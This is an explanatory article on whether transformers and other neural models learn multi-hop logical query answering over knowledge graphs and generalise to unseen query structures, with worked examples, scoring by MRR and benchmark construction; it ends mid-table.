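# Whether transformers learn multi-hop logical entailment from limited training queries and generalise to unseen query structures

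## Logical queries, entailment and the two kinds of generalisation

Knowledge graph query answering means finding every entity that meets a logical condition, given a large and usually incomplete collection of facts. Some questions need a single fact, such as one person's birthplace. Multi-hop questions need several facts in a chain, often joined by "and", "or" and "not". Ordinary database software answers them by looking up each fact and following the links, which works only if every link is there. Researchers have also trained neural networks on the task because a network can make a reasonable prediction when a fact is missing.

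One such network is the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer reads a query as a string of symbols. It has no component built for "and" or "not", so it can learn what those words mean only from examples of queries and their answers. These examples cover a small number of the unlimited possible logical patterns. In *Enhancing Transformers for Generalizable First-Order Logical Entailment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training carries over to other patterns by training transformers on 23 patterns and evaluating them on 32 others.

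### Facts, variables and anchors

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each of which links two entities by a relation. The usual notation puts the relation first: LocatedIn(Fjord University, Oslo). Real graphs are large. FB15k, a much-used extract from the public database Freebase, holds 592,213 facts about 14,951 entities. An invented graph with nine facts and ten entities is enough to show how queries work:

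- Winner(Prize, Ada)
- Winner(Prize, Bruno)
- BirthplaceOf(Rome, Bruno)
- WorksAt(Ada, Fjord University)
- WorksAt(Ada, Rhône University)
- WorksAt(Bruno, Po University)
- LocatedIn(Fjord University, Oslo)
- LocatedIn(Rhône University, Lyon)
- LocatedIn(Po University, Turin)

Ada holds two posts. The relation BirthplaceOf runs from the city to the person, but the direction matters little in practice because Ren, Hu and Leskovec (2020), in *Query2Box*, added the inverse of every fact to their graphs, so a query can follow any link in either direction. The list above omits the inverses to save space.

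Now take the question "In which city is a university that employs a prize winner not born in Rome?" In logical notation it becomes

∃e1, e2: Winner(Prize, e1) ∧ ¬BirthplaceOf(Rome, e1) ∧ WorksAt(e1, e2) ∧ LocatedIn(e2, f)

where ∃ stands for "there exists", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not" (∨, which does not occur here, stands for "or"). The letter f is the free variable, the thing the questioner wants to know. The letters e1 and e2 are existential variables. Some winner and some university must fill those places, but the questioner has no need of their names. Prize and Rome are the anchors, the entities that the query names outright and from which the reasoning starts.

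Yin, Wang and Song (2023) give the formal definitions in *Rethinking Complex Queries on Knowledge Graphs with Neural Link Predictors*. A formula with a free variable is a query, and a formula without one is a sentence, which is either true or false. Replacing f with Oslo turns the query above into the sentence "some prize winner not born in Rome works at some university in Oslo". The answer set contains every entity that makes the sentence true when substituted for the free variable. An existential first-order query is built from single facts and negated single facts using "and", "or" and "there exists", but not "for all". Ren and Leskovec (2020), in *Beta Embeddings for Multi-Hop Logical Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*, leave out "for all" because, they argue, no entity in a real graph connects with all the others.

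Erasing the particular names and relations leaves the query structure:

r1(s1,e1) ∧ ¬r2(s2,e1) ∧ r3(e1,e2) ∧ r4(e2,f)

Here s1 and s2 are placeholders for the anchors. Many questions share this structure, and a model that has learned it should be able to answer any of them if it knows the relevant facts. *Benchmarking the Combinatorial Generalizability of Complex Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Yin and Song, 2021) distinguishes an abstract level, where only the structure is fixed, from a grounded level, where entities and relations fill the blanks.

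### Four operators on sets

A query like this one has a natural order of execution, in which each step takes sets of entities and produces a new set. Four operators are enough. Projection takes a set S and a relation r and returns every entity that r links to some member of S. Intersection ("and") keeps the entities common to two or more sets. Union ("or") combines the sets. Negation takes the complement, every entity in the graph outside the set. The calculation on the nine facts runs as follows.

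1. Project from {Prize} along Winner: {Ada, Bruno}.
2. Project from {Rome} along BirthplaceOf: {Bruno}.
3. Negate the result of step 2: the other nine entities, among them Ada but also Oslo, the Prize and Rome itself.
4. Intersect the results of steps 1 and 3: {Ada}.
5. Project along WorksAt: {Fjord University, Rhône University}.
6. Project along LocatedIn: {Oslo, Lyon}.

The complement in step 3 is an odd collection, and on a real graph it would have thousands of members. This isn't a problem because the intersection in step 4 keeps only the prize winners. For this reason, Wang and colleagues allow negation only as one input to an intersection.

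The literature names query structures with short codes introduced by Ren, Hu and Leskovec, in which p stands for projection, i for intersection and u for union. Ren and Leskovec later added n for negation. The letters appear in the order the operations are executed, and a digit gives the number of hops or of sets to combine.

| Name | Formula | A question with this structure |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | r1(s1,f) | Who won the Prize? |
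| 2p | r1(s1,e1) ∧ r2(e1,f) | Where do winners of the Prize work? |
| 2i | r1(s1,f) ∧ r2(s2,f) | Which winners were born in Rome? |
| 2in | r1(s1,f) ∧ ¬r2(s2,f) | Which winners were not born in Rome? |
| ip | r1(s1,e1) ∧ r2(s2,e1) ∧ r3(e1,f) | Where do winners born in Rome work? |
| pi | r1(s1,e1) ∧ r2(e1,f) ∧ r3(s2,f) | Which universities in Turin employ a winner? |
| inp | r1(s1,e1) ∧ ¬r2(s2,e1) ∧ r3(e1,f) | Where do winners not born in Rome work? |
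| 2u | r1(s1,f) ∨ r2(s2,f) | Who won the Prize or was born in Rome? |
| in2p | r1(s1,e1) ∧ ¬r2(s2,e1) ∧ r3(e1,e2) ∧ r4(e2,f) | In which city is a university that employs a winner not born in Rome? |

The running example is therefore an in2p query. Zheng and colleagues use the same structure to explain their test: they train a model on 2in and 2p and expect it to handle their combination, in2p. But their training set also contains inp, which is only one hop short of in2p. Ren and Leskovec's example of inp asks for the presidents of European countries that have never held the World Cup, and asking for those presidents' birthplaces would make it in2p. The step from inp to in2p is therefore small. A model that fails on in2p has learned very little about composition, but success is weaker evidence about combinations further from the training set.

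A query with "or" can be written in more than one equivalent form. Take the query that asks where the people work who won the Prize or were born in Rome. It applies the union first and the projection second, a structure called "up". An equivalent query asks separately where prize winners work and where people born in Rome work, then combines the two answer sets. This second version is in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of parts that each use only "and", "not" and single facts. Ren, Hu and Leskovec rewrote every query this way so that their model handled union only in the last step. The rewriting can make a query much larger. Ren and Leskovec point out that a query which joins n two-way choices by "and" turns into 2ⁿ separate parts, so ten choices give 1,024. They also tried expressing "or" through the other operators, since the union of two sets is the complement of the intersection of their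 complements.

Zheng and colleagues included existential queries that set operations cannot capture. An example is "Which university employs a prize winner who also studied there?", whose structure is called 2m. Intersecting the set of universities that employ a winner with the set of universities where a winner studied would wrongly accept a university that employs Ada and once taught Bruno. The query requires one person to fill both roles, so a correct method has to keep track of which person led to which university.

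Negation can also be ambiguous, as Yin and colleagues found in the structure pni. In Ren and Leskovec's version, the negation covers everything reached by two hops, as in "Which universities in Turin employ no prize winner?" This is a "for all" condition, since every winner must work somewhere else. The formula that Zheng and colleagues list under the same name negates only the second fact, so it corresponds to "For which universities in Turin is there some prize winner who does not work there?" On the nine facts, the first question has no answer, since Bruno works at Po University. The answer to the second is Po University, since Ada does not work there. The pni scores from the two benchmarks are therefore for different questions.

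### What a missing fact does

Knowledge graphs are never complete, so the field adopts the open-world assumption. Under this assumption, as *Exploring the Paradigm Shift from Grounding to Skolemization for Complex Query Answering* (2025) states, a fact absent from the graph may still be true. Yin and colleagues express the same idea by treating the observed graph as part of a complete graph that nobody has.

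If we delete LocatedIn(Rhône University, Lyon) from the example, steps 1 to 5 give the same results, but the last projection finds only Oslo. A search of the graph can no longer find Lyon, although it is still a correct answer in the world the graph describes.

If we restore that fact and delete BirthplaceOf(Rome, Bruno) instead, step 2 returns the empty set. Its complement is all ten entities, so the intersection in step 4 keeps both Ada and Bruno. The final answer set is {Oslo, Lyon, Turin}. Turin is wrongly included because the procedure treats an unrecorded fact as false. Zheng and colleagues define negation this way, counting a negated fact as true when the graph does not contain the fact. This is hard to reconcile with the open-world assumption, under which a missing record of Bruno's birthplace does not show that he was born outside Rome.

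For queries without negation, removing facts can only shrink the answer set, and Ren, Hu and Leskovec rely on this when they treat the answers from a smaller graph as a subset of the answers from a larger one. For queries with negation, removing a fact can also add an answer, so the subset relation can fail. Wang and colleagues adjusted their scoring to account for this. On negated queries, they don't penalise a model for ranking highly an answer like Turin, which is correct on the training facts but incorrect on the full ones.

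### Two shifts and four cells

Experimenters deliberately withhold facts to measure how a model handles incompleteness. They divide the facts into three groups, which in FB15k are 483,142 for training, 50,000 for validation (tuning settings) and 59,071 for the final test. The model trains only on answers that follow from the training facts. For the test, they recompute the answers with the withheld facts restored, and the new answers require more than the training data. Zheng and colleagues don't count new answers that the validation facts are enough to reveal.

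They describe the set-up in terms of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it is later given. The joint distribution of a query X and its answer set Y factors into P(X), the distribution of queries, and P(Y|X), the distribution of answer sets for a given query. Either factor can change between training and test.

New query structures change P(X), which statisticians call covariate shift. If the training set contains no in2p queries and the test set contains thousands, the mixture of questions changes while each question keeps its meaning. Withheld facts change P(Y|X), which is a concept shift. With LocatedIn(Rhône University, Lyon) withheld, the correct answer set for the running example is {Oslo} in training and {Oslo, Lyon} at test time, even though the question is the same.

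A test can involve either change, both or neither, so the table has four cells. They all use one small case in which only the fact about Rhône University is withheld. The 2p query is "In which cities does Ada work?" and the in2p query is the running example.

| | Training-graph answer | Missing-fact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure (2p) | Oslo | Lyon |
| Unseen structure (in2p) | Oslo | Lyon |

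Both rows use the same two cities. Within a column, the answer stays the same and only the logical route to it changes, so a drop in score between the rows suggests a problem with the query structure. Each row keeps the query fixed, while the columns differ in whether the training data contained every fact on the route. Zheng and colleagues label the rows ID (Q) and OOD (Q), for queries in and out of the training distribution, and the columns ID (K) and OOD (K), for knowledge. In real test sets, unseen structures also tend to be longer than seen ones and to depend on more facts, so the rows differ in more than novelty.

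### Scoring a ranking

The models do not output a set of answers. They give every entity in the graph a score, and sorting by score produces a ranking. The standard measure of its quality is mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. For a query q with a set A of answers to be scored,

MRR(q) = (1/|A|) · Σ 1/rank(v), summed over the answers v in A.

Suppose a model trained without the fact about Rhône University receives the running example and ranks Turin first, then Oslo, Rome and Lyon. Ren, Hu and Leskovec, like Wang and colleagues, rank each correct answer against the non-answers only, so that correct answers do not lower one another's ranks. Oslo, the training-graph answer, is below one non-answer, Turin, so it has rank 2 and a reciprocal rank of 1/2, or 50%. Lyon, the missing-fact answer, is below two non-answers, Turin and Rome, so it has rank 3 (not 4, because Oslo does not count) and a reciprocal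 rank of 1/3, or 33.3%. An evaluation that combined both answers into one score would report their mean, 41.7%.

The next step is to average over all queries with the same structure. Ren, Hu and Leskovec average by query rather than by answer because a generic question with hundreds of answers would otherwise outweigh a precise question with two. Zheng and colleagues then average over structures, so a simple 1p structure and a six-fact structure count equally in the headline figure.

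MRR rewards first places heavily. Two answers ranked 1 and 100 average 50.5, slightly more than the 50 for two answers that both rank second. A score of 20 could therefore mean that the answers all rank around fifth, or that one in five ranks first and the rest rank very low. Either way, 20 is far above chance. On FB15k-237, a harder version of FB15k with 14,505 entities, a random ranking would have an MRR of about 0.07 on the same scale for a single answer.

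### Entailment and plausible guessing

Zheng and colleagues use the term "logical entailment" in their paper's title, and the word "entailment" fits some of the four cells better than others. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every possible situation in which the premises are true. *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* (2018) bases a network directly on this definition. The network evaluates a pair of formulas in many "possible worlds" and combines the results.

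By that standard, the training facts entail that Ada works in Oslo, because this is true in every situation where she works at Fjord University and Fjord University is in Oslo. They do not entail that she works in Lyon. With the ninth fact withheld, the other eight are consistent with Rhône University being in Marseille. A model that still ranks Lyon near the top has made a good guess from regularities in the data. For example, the graph might also record that the university's teaching hospital is in Lyon, and hospitals usually share a city with their universities. Predicting a single missing fact in this way is usually called link prediction. It can be useful, but it is induction, so a high score on it does not show that a model reasons deductively.

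*Faithful Embeddings for Knowledge Base Queries* (Sun, Arnold and colleagues, 2020) separates answers that known facts entail from answers that known facts "plausibly" entail, and calls a system logically faithful if it behaves like a conventional inference engine on the first group. Query2Box, then the leading neural method, did quite poorly on that group in the paper's experiments. This had gone unnoticed because the standard evaluation scored only answers that depend on missing facts, on the view that a database could find the others. Sun and colleagues conjecture that a model that generalises well lacks the capacity to store a large graph accurately, unless its internal representations grow impractically big. *Logic Embeddings for Complex Query Answering* (2021) also uses queries without missing links to test faithful deduction. Entailment in the strict sense can therefore be tested only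 on answers that follow from the training graph.

Even there, negation needs an extra premise. A knowledge graph contains only positive facts, and no set of positive facts entails that Ada was not born in Rome, because all nine facts are consistent with her having been born there. Oslo follows as an answer to the running example only if we also assume that the list of birthplaces is complete. Zheng and colleagues build that assumption into their definition, as database systems commonly do. A high training-graph score on negated structures then shows that a model has learned to treat unrecorded facts as false. When the training facts are incomplete, an answer like Turin can even count as correct under this convention.

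The other complication is that the transformer in Zheng and colleagues' experiments never has access to the graph, in training or at the test, whereas the six-step calculation used it at every projection. The transformer receives only the query, as a string of symbols, and ranks all entities, so any facts it uses about Ada or Oslo must already be in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The training set helps by including every one-hop query on the training graph, so that each training fact appears at least once as a question on its own, with its answer.

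A model can therefore get a training-graph answer wrong either because it failed to store a fact or because it misapplied an operator, and the MRR is the same either way. If a model applies every operator correctly and recalls each fact independently with probability 0.9, it will have all the facts it needs for 81 per cent of answers that rest on two facts, 73 per cent of those that rest on three, and 48 per cent of those that rest on seven, as in the longest unseen structure in Zheng and colleagues' test. Even a model that has learned "and", "not" and "there exists" perfectly can therefore be expected to show some decline from short seen structures to long unseen ones.

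## How different models acquire the meaning of "and", "or" and "not"

To answer an in2p query, a model needs information about prize winners, birthplaces and universities, and a way to combine it. Models always learn the information from training, but their design determines how much of the logic they must also learn. In Complex Query Decomposition and its successors, programmers write the logical operators as formulas. Operator-by-operator encoders have a separate module for each operator, partly designed and partly trained, and run the modules in the order set by the query. Sequence encoders, which include the transformers in Zheng and colleagues' study, have neither formulas nor modules for the operators.

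### Logic written as formulas

Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues (2020) introduced Complex Query Decomposition (CQD) in *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors*. Its only trained part is a link predictor called ComplEx, which gives every entity and relation a vector of complex numbers. To score the fact WorksAt(Ada, Fjord University), ComplEx multiplies Ada's vector, the relation's vector and the complex conjugate of the university's vector coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products and takes the real part. CQD rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The link predictor is trained only on single facts, never on queries containing "and" or "or".

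CQD joins the scores with a t-norm, which extends "and" from the two values true and false to all numbers between 0 and 1. A t-norm ⊤ gives the same result whatever the order or grouping of its inputs, never falls when an input rises, and returns x for the inputs x and 1. The product t-norm multiplies its inputs, and the Gödel t-norm takes the smaller one. The matching extension of "or" is the t-conorm

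⊥(x, y) = 1 − ⊤(1 − x, 1 − y),

which for the product works out as x + y − xy. If one fact scores 0.9 and another 0.6, the product versions give 0.54 for "both" and 0.96 for "at least one". On inputs of exactly 0 and 1, all t-norms and t-conorms agree with the ordinary truth tables.

Negation can be 1 − x. Suppose that a link predictor gives 0.9 to each recorded fact in the running example, 0.1 to BirthplaceOf(Rome, Ada), and 0.6 to the withheld fact LocatedIn(Rhône University, Lyon). The query asks for the city of a university that employs a prize winner not born in Rome, and the three cities score as follows:

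- Oslo, through Ada and Fjord University: 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656
- Lyon, through Ada and Rhône University: 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.437
- Turin, through Bruno and Po University: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.073

Both correct cities rank above Turin, and Lyon does so even though its last link is missing from the graph.

Each line uses the best choice of person and university for its city, because CQD interprets "there exists" as a maximum over all choices. Finding this maximum takes the most computation. On FB15k, the two existential variables of an in2p query allow about 224 million combinations for every candidate answer. CQD therefore uses a beam search. It scores all entities as possible winners and keeps the best k, finds the k most likely workplaces for each of those, finds cities in the same way, and ranks the remaining candidates by their full scores. Arakelyan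 and colleagues tried values of k up to 256, so their beam could not hold all the winners of a prize with 300.

The search assigns an entity to every variable, which makes its mistakes visible. One test query was for the international organisations that include Thomas Aquinas's country of nationality. CQD's logic was sound and it ranked the four correct organisations first, but it reached them through the wrong country.

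The original CQD had no negation. Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2023) added it in *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* and explained why the formula 1 − x can go wrong. A link predictor is trained to answer one-hop questions, which doesn't put the scores for different relations on a common scale. Suppose it gives Bruno 0.3 for having been born in Rome and Ada 0.03. It ranks the two correctly, but "not born in Rome" scores 0.7 for Bruno, which raises Turin to 0.51, above Lyon at 0.47. To correct this, they replaced each score s with s(1 + α) + β, where a small network computes α and β from the vectors of the relation and the two entities. This network is trained on complex queries, but it only adjusts the scale of the scores, and the operators keep their fixed meaning.

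*Answering Complex Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs via Query Computation Tree Optimization* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2022) replaced the beam with an exact calculation called QTO. It follows the same order as the six-step calculation on sets, but keeps a score for every entity in the graph. At a projection, QTO gives each entity its best score over all possible predecessors. To score Lyon, for instance, it multiplies each university's own score by the score for that university being in Lyon, then takes the largest result. Keeping only the maximum is exact as long as the query is tree-shaped, because its branches are then independent.

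QTO also scores every recorded fact at exactly 1 and caps all other facts at 0.9999. In a query without negation, the answers that follow from recorded facts then score 1 and all other entities score less, so QTO is certain to find those answers. This guarantee doesn't hold for queries with negation, because under the open-world assumption an unrecorded fact may be true and can score above 0. For example, if BirthplaceOf(Rome, Ada) scores 0.1, Oslo scores 1 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9, although it is a training-graph answer.

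*Neural-Symbolic Models for Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Zhu, Galkin and colleagues, 2022) introduced GNN-QE, which keeps the product formulas for "and", "or" and "not" and trains only the projection. A graph neural network passes information along the links of the graph to turn one weighted set of entities into another. Lookup alone can answer every training query, so the researchers hid some of the needed links during training to keep the network from learning only lookup. They prefer formulas to trained operators because trained operators need not obey the laws of logic, and the errors may add up along a chain. The product formulas break some of these laws too. "A and A" should have the same value as A, but 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. If A scores 0.5, the contradiction "A and not A" scores 0.25. Still, each formula's output stays between 0 and 1, so it is always valid input for the next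 formula. *Neural Graph Reasoning* (2023), a survey of the field, also mentions this advantage.

Formulas can also cover queries that operations on sets cannot express. Yin and colleagues' method, FIT, defines a truth value for every existential formula, however its variables connect. For "Which university employs a prize winner who also studied there?", it scores each university by its best single person, multiplying that person's scores for winning, working there and having studied there. This generality requires more computing time. Yin and colleagues show that the time grows only linearly with length for tree-shaped queries, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Neural Scalable Symbolic Search Framework for Complex Logical Queries* (2026) addresses search for queries with several free variables.

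With fixed logic, an unseen structure should be no harder than a seen one of the same size. CQD trains only on single-hop queries, and its formulas apply to in2p exactly as they apply to 2p. Scores should fall only where weak link predictions accumulate or the search drops a good candidate. CQD is not entirely independent of complex queries, because Arakelyan and colleagues used validation queries to choose between the product and Gödel t-norms for each structure. A good score on unseen structures is not evidence that a network has learned logic, because the programmers supplied the logic. Such systems can serve as a yardstick for transformers, since they indicate how well a model could do with correct operators and imperfect facts.

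### A module for each operator

Ren and colleagues designed Query2Box to avoid searching through combinations of entities. It represents a whole answer set as one box in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and its operators turn boxes into other boxes. Ren and Leskovec's model BetaE replaced the boxes with probability distributions. *ConE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used cones, which in two dimensions are sectors of a circle.

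| | Query2Box | BetaE | ConE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer set | A box, with a centre and a half-width in each dimension | A list of Beta distributions, each with parameters α and β | A list of sectors, each with a direction and an opening angle |
| Projection | Add the relation's own centre and half-width | A separate network for each relation | Add the relation's vector, then apply a shared network |
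| Intersection | Weighted average of the centres; smallest half-width times a factor below 1 | Weighted average of the parameters | Weighted average of the directions; smallest angle times a factor below 1 |
| Negation | None | Replace α and β with 1/α and 1/β | Opposite direction; 360° minus the angle |

Small networks compute the weights and factors in the intersection row, so all three models learn "and" partly through training. All three can handle "or" by rewriting the query in disjunctive normal form.

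ConE can handle the whole in2p example, shown here in one dimension. Projecting from Prize along Winner might give the sector from 10° to 70°, and projecting from Rome along BirthplaceOf might give the sector from 50° to 90°. Negation turns the second sector into its complement, everything outside 50° to 90°. The correct intersection is then the sector from 10° to 50°, which is centred on 30° and is 40° wide. The intersection module can produce this sector, but only if training has given it weights that average the two input directions to 30° and a factor that multiplies the smaller width, 60°, by two thirds for these inputs. Two more projections, along WorksAt and LocatedIn, give the final sector, and the model ranks cities by their distance from it.

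Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the trained modules match real set operations. If a set A lies inside a set B, the projection of A should lie inside the projection of B. On 8,000 random pairs of nested cones, an average of 81 per cent of A's projection lay inside B's. For intersection, the overlap between the computed and true results averaged 61 per cent of the region the two covered together, which the researchers consider a good approximation. An error of that size can occur every time the module runs, though the model may be more accurate on cones from real queries than on these random ones. A test with real queries gave better results. The training data contained no intersections with empty answer sets, yet the computed cones were usually narrower for empty intersections than for those with more than five answers. Ranking queries by cone angle separated the two kinds with an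 AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Query2Box cannot run the example, because the region outside a box is not a box. Its intersection operation is also approximate by design. Ren and colleagues considered using the exact overlap of the boxes but found the trained operation more expressive and robust.

BetaE satisfies some laws of logic exactly. Taking the reciprocal of the parameters twice restores the originals, so "not not A" equals A, and intersecting a set with itself leaves it unchanged. "A and not A" should be empty, but BetaE can return an ordinary answer set not far from A. For example, if A is a distribution with α = 4 and β = 2, it peaks at 0.75, and its negation has the parameters 0.25 and 0.5. If the intersection module weights the two equally, the result has the parameters 2.125 and 1.25 and peaks at 0.82. Zhang and colleagues argue that contradictory queries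 make no sense in practice, so a model need not represent them.

In all of these models, training moves correct answers towards the query's region and other entities away from it. If d is the distance between an entity and the region, the loss for a correct answer v and k randomly chosen non-answers v′ is

L = −log σ(γ − d(v)) − (1/k) Σ log σ(d(v′) − γ),

where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and γ is a fixed margin. The loss is small when the answer is closer than γ and the non-answers are further away. It depends only on the final region. On an inp query, no term in the loss checks whether the region after the intersection really contains the winners not born in Rome.

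A program composes the modules by calling them one after another in the order set by the query's structure, and it uses the same intersection module for every "and". Every module's output has the same format as its input, so the modules can run in any sequence. A model trained on 2in and 2p already contains every part it needs for in2p.

Encoders of this kind should therefore handle new arrangements of familiar operators, and accuracy should decline gradually as queries get longer rather than drop suddenly when the structure is unseen. If each module computes its set operation accurately for any input, generalisation follows from the design. But a module trained on one range of inputs may fail on another. For example, a WorksAt projection trained only on single people may perform badly on a region produced by an intersection. The modules also cannot run the queries that need FIT. *ROG* (Zhang,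 Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the step-by-step execution but replaces the trained modules with a large language model, which answers one single-operator subquery at a time using relevant facts retrieved from the graph.

### Queries as strings of tokens

An operator-by-operator encoder works from the anchors towards the answer, without using later parts of the query at each step. For example, when it intersects the prize winners with the people not born in Rome, it does not use the next step, which finds where they work. Kotnis, Lawrence and Niepert (2020), in *Answering Complex Queries in Knowledge Graphs with Bidirectional Sequence Encoders*, considered this a weakness and used a transformer, which processes the whole query at once. Using later steps could help when facts are missing, since a relation such as WorksAt suggests that the unknown entity is a person.

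The BiQE model splits a query into paths that run from the unknown answer back to each anchor. "Where do winners born in Rome work?" becomes the path blank, WorksAt, Winner, Prize and the path blank, WorksAt, BirthplaceOf, Rome. The model then predicts what fills the blank. Position numbering restarts at zero for each path, so the order of the paths doesn't matter, as with conditions joined by "and". BiQE therefore has this property of "and" built in, though it has no operator for "and". It cannot represent "not" or "or", so it cannot take the in2p example. The paths also leave out the existential variables, so different queries can produce the same paths. "Which universities employ a prize winner and also employ someone born in Rome?" gives the same two paths as the first question, although two different people could satisfy it and the first question requires one person to meet both conditions.

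Bai, Zheng and Song (2023), in *Sequential Query Encoding for Complex Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs*, found a notation that covers all four operators. Their method, SQE, writes the query from the last operation back to the anchors, with brackets to show what belongs together. With P for projection, I for intersection and N for negation, the in2p example is

( P LocatedIn ( P WorksAt ( I ( P Winner Prize ) ( N ( P BirthplaceOf Rome ) ) ) ) )

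Each bracket, letter and name is one token, which makes 24 tokens in all. A single table assigns every token a vector, which is 400 numbers long in the experiments. The table has rows for entities, relations, operators and brackets, and the model treats the row for N the same way as the row for Rome.

A transformer then updates the vectors by self-attention. From the vector of each token i it computes three new ones, qᵢ, kᵢ and vᵢ, by multiplying with trained matrices. The output for token i is a weighted average of the v vectors of all the tokens, in which token j has the weight

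aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of the q and k vectors. A large product qᵢ·kⱼ means that token i takes up a lot of information from token j. In the example, the vector for BirthplaceOf could take up information from N, so that later layers treat the condition as one to exclude. Nothing forces this to happen. It depends entirely on the matrices that training produces. Bai and colleagues used sixteen such calculations side by side in each layer, and three layers. The output at the first position serves as the query vector, a summary of the entire question.

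To rank the answers, SQE takes the inner product of the query vector e_q with a vector e_v for every entity v in the graph. A softmax turns these products into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(v | q) = exp(e_q·e_v) / Σ exp(e_q·e_w), summed over all entities w.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(v | q) over all pairs of a training query and one of its answers. In the graph of ten entities with the Lyon fact withheld, Oslo is the only training answer to the running example. If the inner product is 4 for Oslo, 3 for Turin and 0 for the other eight, Oslo has a probability of 0.66 and the loss is 0.42. A training step then raises Oslo's score and lowers all the others, Turin's most because it has the highest probability among the wrong answers. It also slightly changes the attention matrices and the vectors of the tokens in the query, including N's.

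Because the probabilities in the loss sum to 1, two correct answers cannot both score above 0.5, so the outputs rank the entities but are not truth values like the scores in CQD. The loss also penalises correct answers that depend on missing facts. With the Lyon fact withheld, Lyon counts as a wrong answer to "In which cities does Ada work?", and every training step on that question lowers its score. When the model still finds such answers, it does so through similarities between entities.

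A model has to learn the meaning of N from many small corrections of this kind. The queries for "Which winners were born in Rome?" and "Which winners were not born in Rome?" differ only in the N and its brackets, but the answer changes from Bruno to Ada. Thousands of such contrasts could teach a model to exclude whatever follows N. They could also teach it the cruder rule of skipping the negated condition. If only 3 of a prize's 100 winners were born in Rome, a model that does this still returns all 97 correct answers and only 3 wrong ones.

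A model could also learn what N does in the training structures without learning what it does elsewhere. The part of the in2p string that begins with the I and its opening bracket is a complete 2in query of 16 tokens. On its own it starts at position 1, but inside the in2p string it starts at position 7. A transformer may not treat the two as the same expression, depending largely on how it encodes position.

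The design of a sequence encoder is therefore not enough to predict firmly how it will handle unseen structures. A model that has learned a general rule for each operator should answer in2p queries about as well as seen queries of similar length, while one that has learned a separate routine for each training structure should fail. The best argument for expecting general rules is that one rule for N that works everywhere takes less capacity than a different rule for each of Zheng and colleagues' 23 training structures. Sequence encoders also accept any query that can be written as a string, including those that set operations cannot express.

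Unlike SQE, operator-by-operator encoders receive the order of execution and use modules designed around set operations. Bai and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences with a Tree-LSTM. An ordinary LSTM reads the tokens one at a time and carries a memory forward, whereas a Tree-LSTM connects the same kind of unit along the branches of the query, from the anchors to the answer. It therefore receives the order of execution, but like SQE it has to learn from data what each operator means. On unseen structures it was better than the ordinary LSTM at training-graph answers, but on seen structures it was worse. Receiving the order of execution thus helped with new structures even without built-in logic.

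Results from the Tree-LSTM also suggest a possible advantage of sequence encoders. When Bai and colleagues removed the Tree-LSTM's memory, which keeps the training signal from fading along a chain of units, its accuracy fell sharply. They suspect that operator-by-operator encoders may have a similar problem, because their designers focused more on logic than on whether long chains of modules train well.

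## Benchmarks that hold out query structures

Researchers test whether a model has learned general rules for the operators by giving it query structures that were absent from its training set. Ren and colleagues trained Query2Box on five structures (1p, 2p, 3p, 2i and 3i) and tested it on those five and four new ones (ip, pi, 2u and up). Later benchmarks follow much the same procedure with more structures, up to 741 in the largest.

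### Building the queries

The benchmark builders first divide a knowledge graph's facts into training, validation and test sets, in a ratio that Bai and colleagues give as 8:1:1. They then form three nested graphs. The smallest contains only the training facts, the next adds the validation facts, and the largest adds the test facts.

Ren and colleagues chose their query structures by hand, but Wang and colleagues used a grammar to generate the structures for their benchmark, EFO-1-QA. Each structure is a nested expression in which e stands for an anchor and p, i, u and n stand for the operators. The structure 2in, for example, is written (i,(p,(e)),(n,(p,(e)))). A program generates every structure that has at most three anchors, has at most three projections or negations on any path from the answer to an anchor, and uses negation only as an input to an intersection. This gives 301 structures,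 of which 3 have one anchor, 26 have two and 272 have three. Each extra anchor multiplies the number by about ten, so no training set could cover more than the smallest structures.

A program then fills each structure with entities and relations. Filling the blanks at random would mostly produce questions without answers. On the nine-fact graph there are 160 ways to fill in 2p (ten anchors, and four relations for each hop), and only four of them have an answer. The program therefore starts from an answer and works backwards. For the in2p example, it could go like this:

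1. Pick an entity to serve as an answer, such as Oslo.
2. The last operation is a projection, so pick a link that leads to Oslo: LocatedIn, from Fjord University.
3. The operation before it is also a projection, so pick a link that leads to Fjord University: WorksAt, from Ada.
4. The operation before that is an intersection, so both of its branches must keep Ada. For the positive branch, pick a link that leads to Ada: Winner, from the Prize, which becomes an anchor.
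5. For the negated branch, pick a relation and an anchor that do not lead to Ada: BirthplaceOf and Rome.

If step 5 used Turin instead of Rome, the negation would exclude nobody, because the graph records no one born in Turin, and a model that ignored "not" would score just as well. *EFOk-CQA* (Yin, Fei and colleagues, 2023) guards against this by filling in the positive part first and then choosing a negated fact that rules out at least one combination of entities. The negation may still leave the final answer set unchanged, which the method doesn't check because doing so for every query would take too much computation.

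Finally, the program runs each query on both the training graph and the full graph to separate training-graph answers from missing-fact answers. Later audits found that many missing-fact answers need only one withheld fact.

Bai and colleagues draw training queries from the training graph and test queries from the full graph, for both seen and unseen structures. Tests on seen structures therefore mostly use new combinations of entities and relations. One-hop queries in the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues are an exception. A one-hop test query with an answer in the training graph always repeats a training question, so its score measures only memorisation.

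### The three graphs

Nearly all of this work uses the same three graphs.

| Graph | Entities | Relations | Facts | Training, validation and test facts (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 14,951 | 1,345 | 592,213 | 82, 8, 10 |
| FB15k-237 | 14,505 | 237 | 310,079 | 88, 6, 7 |
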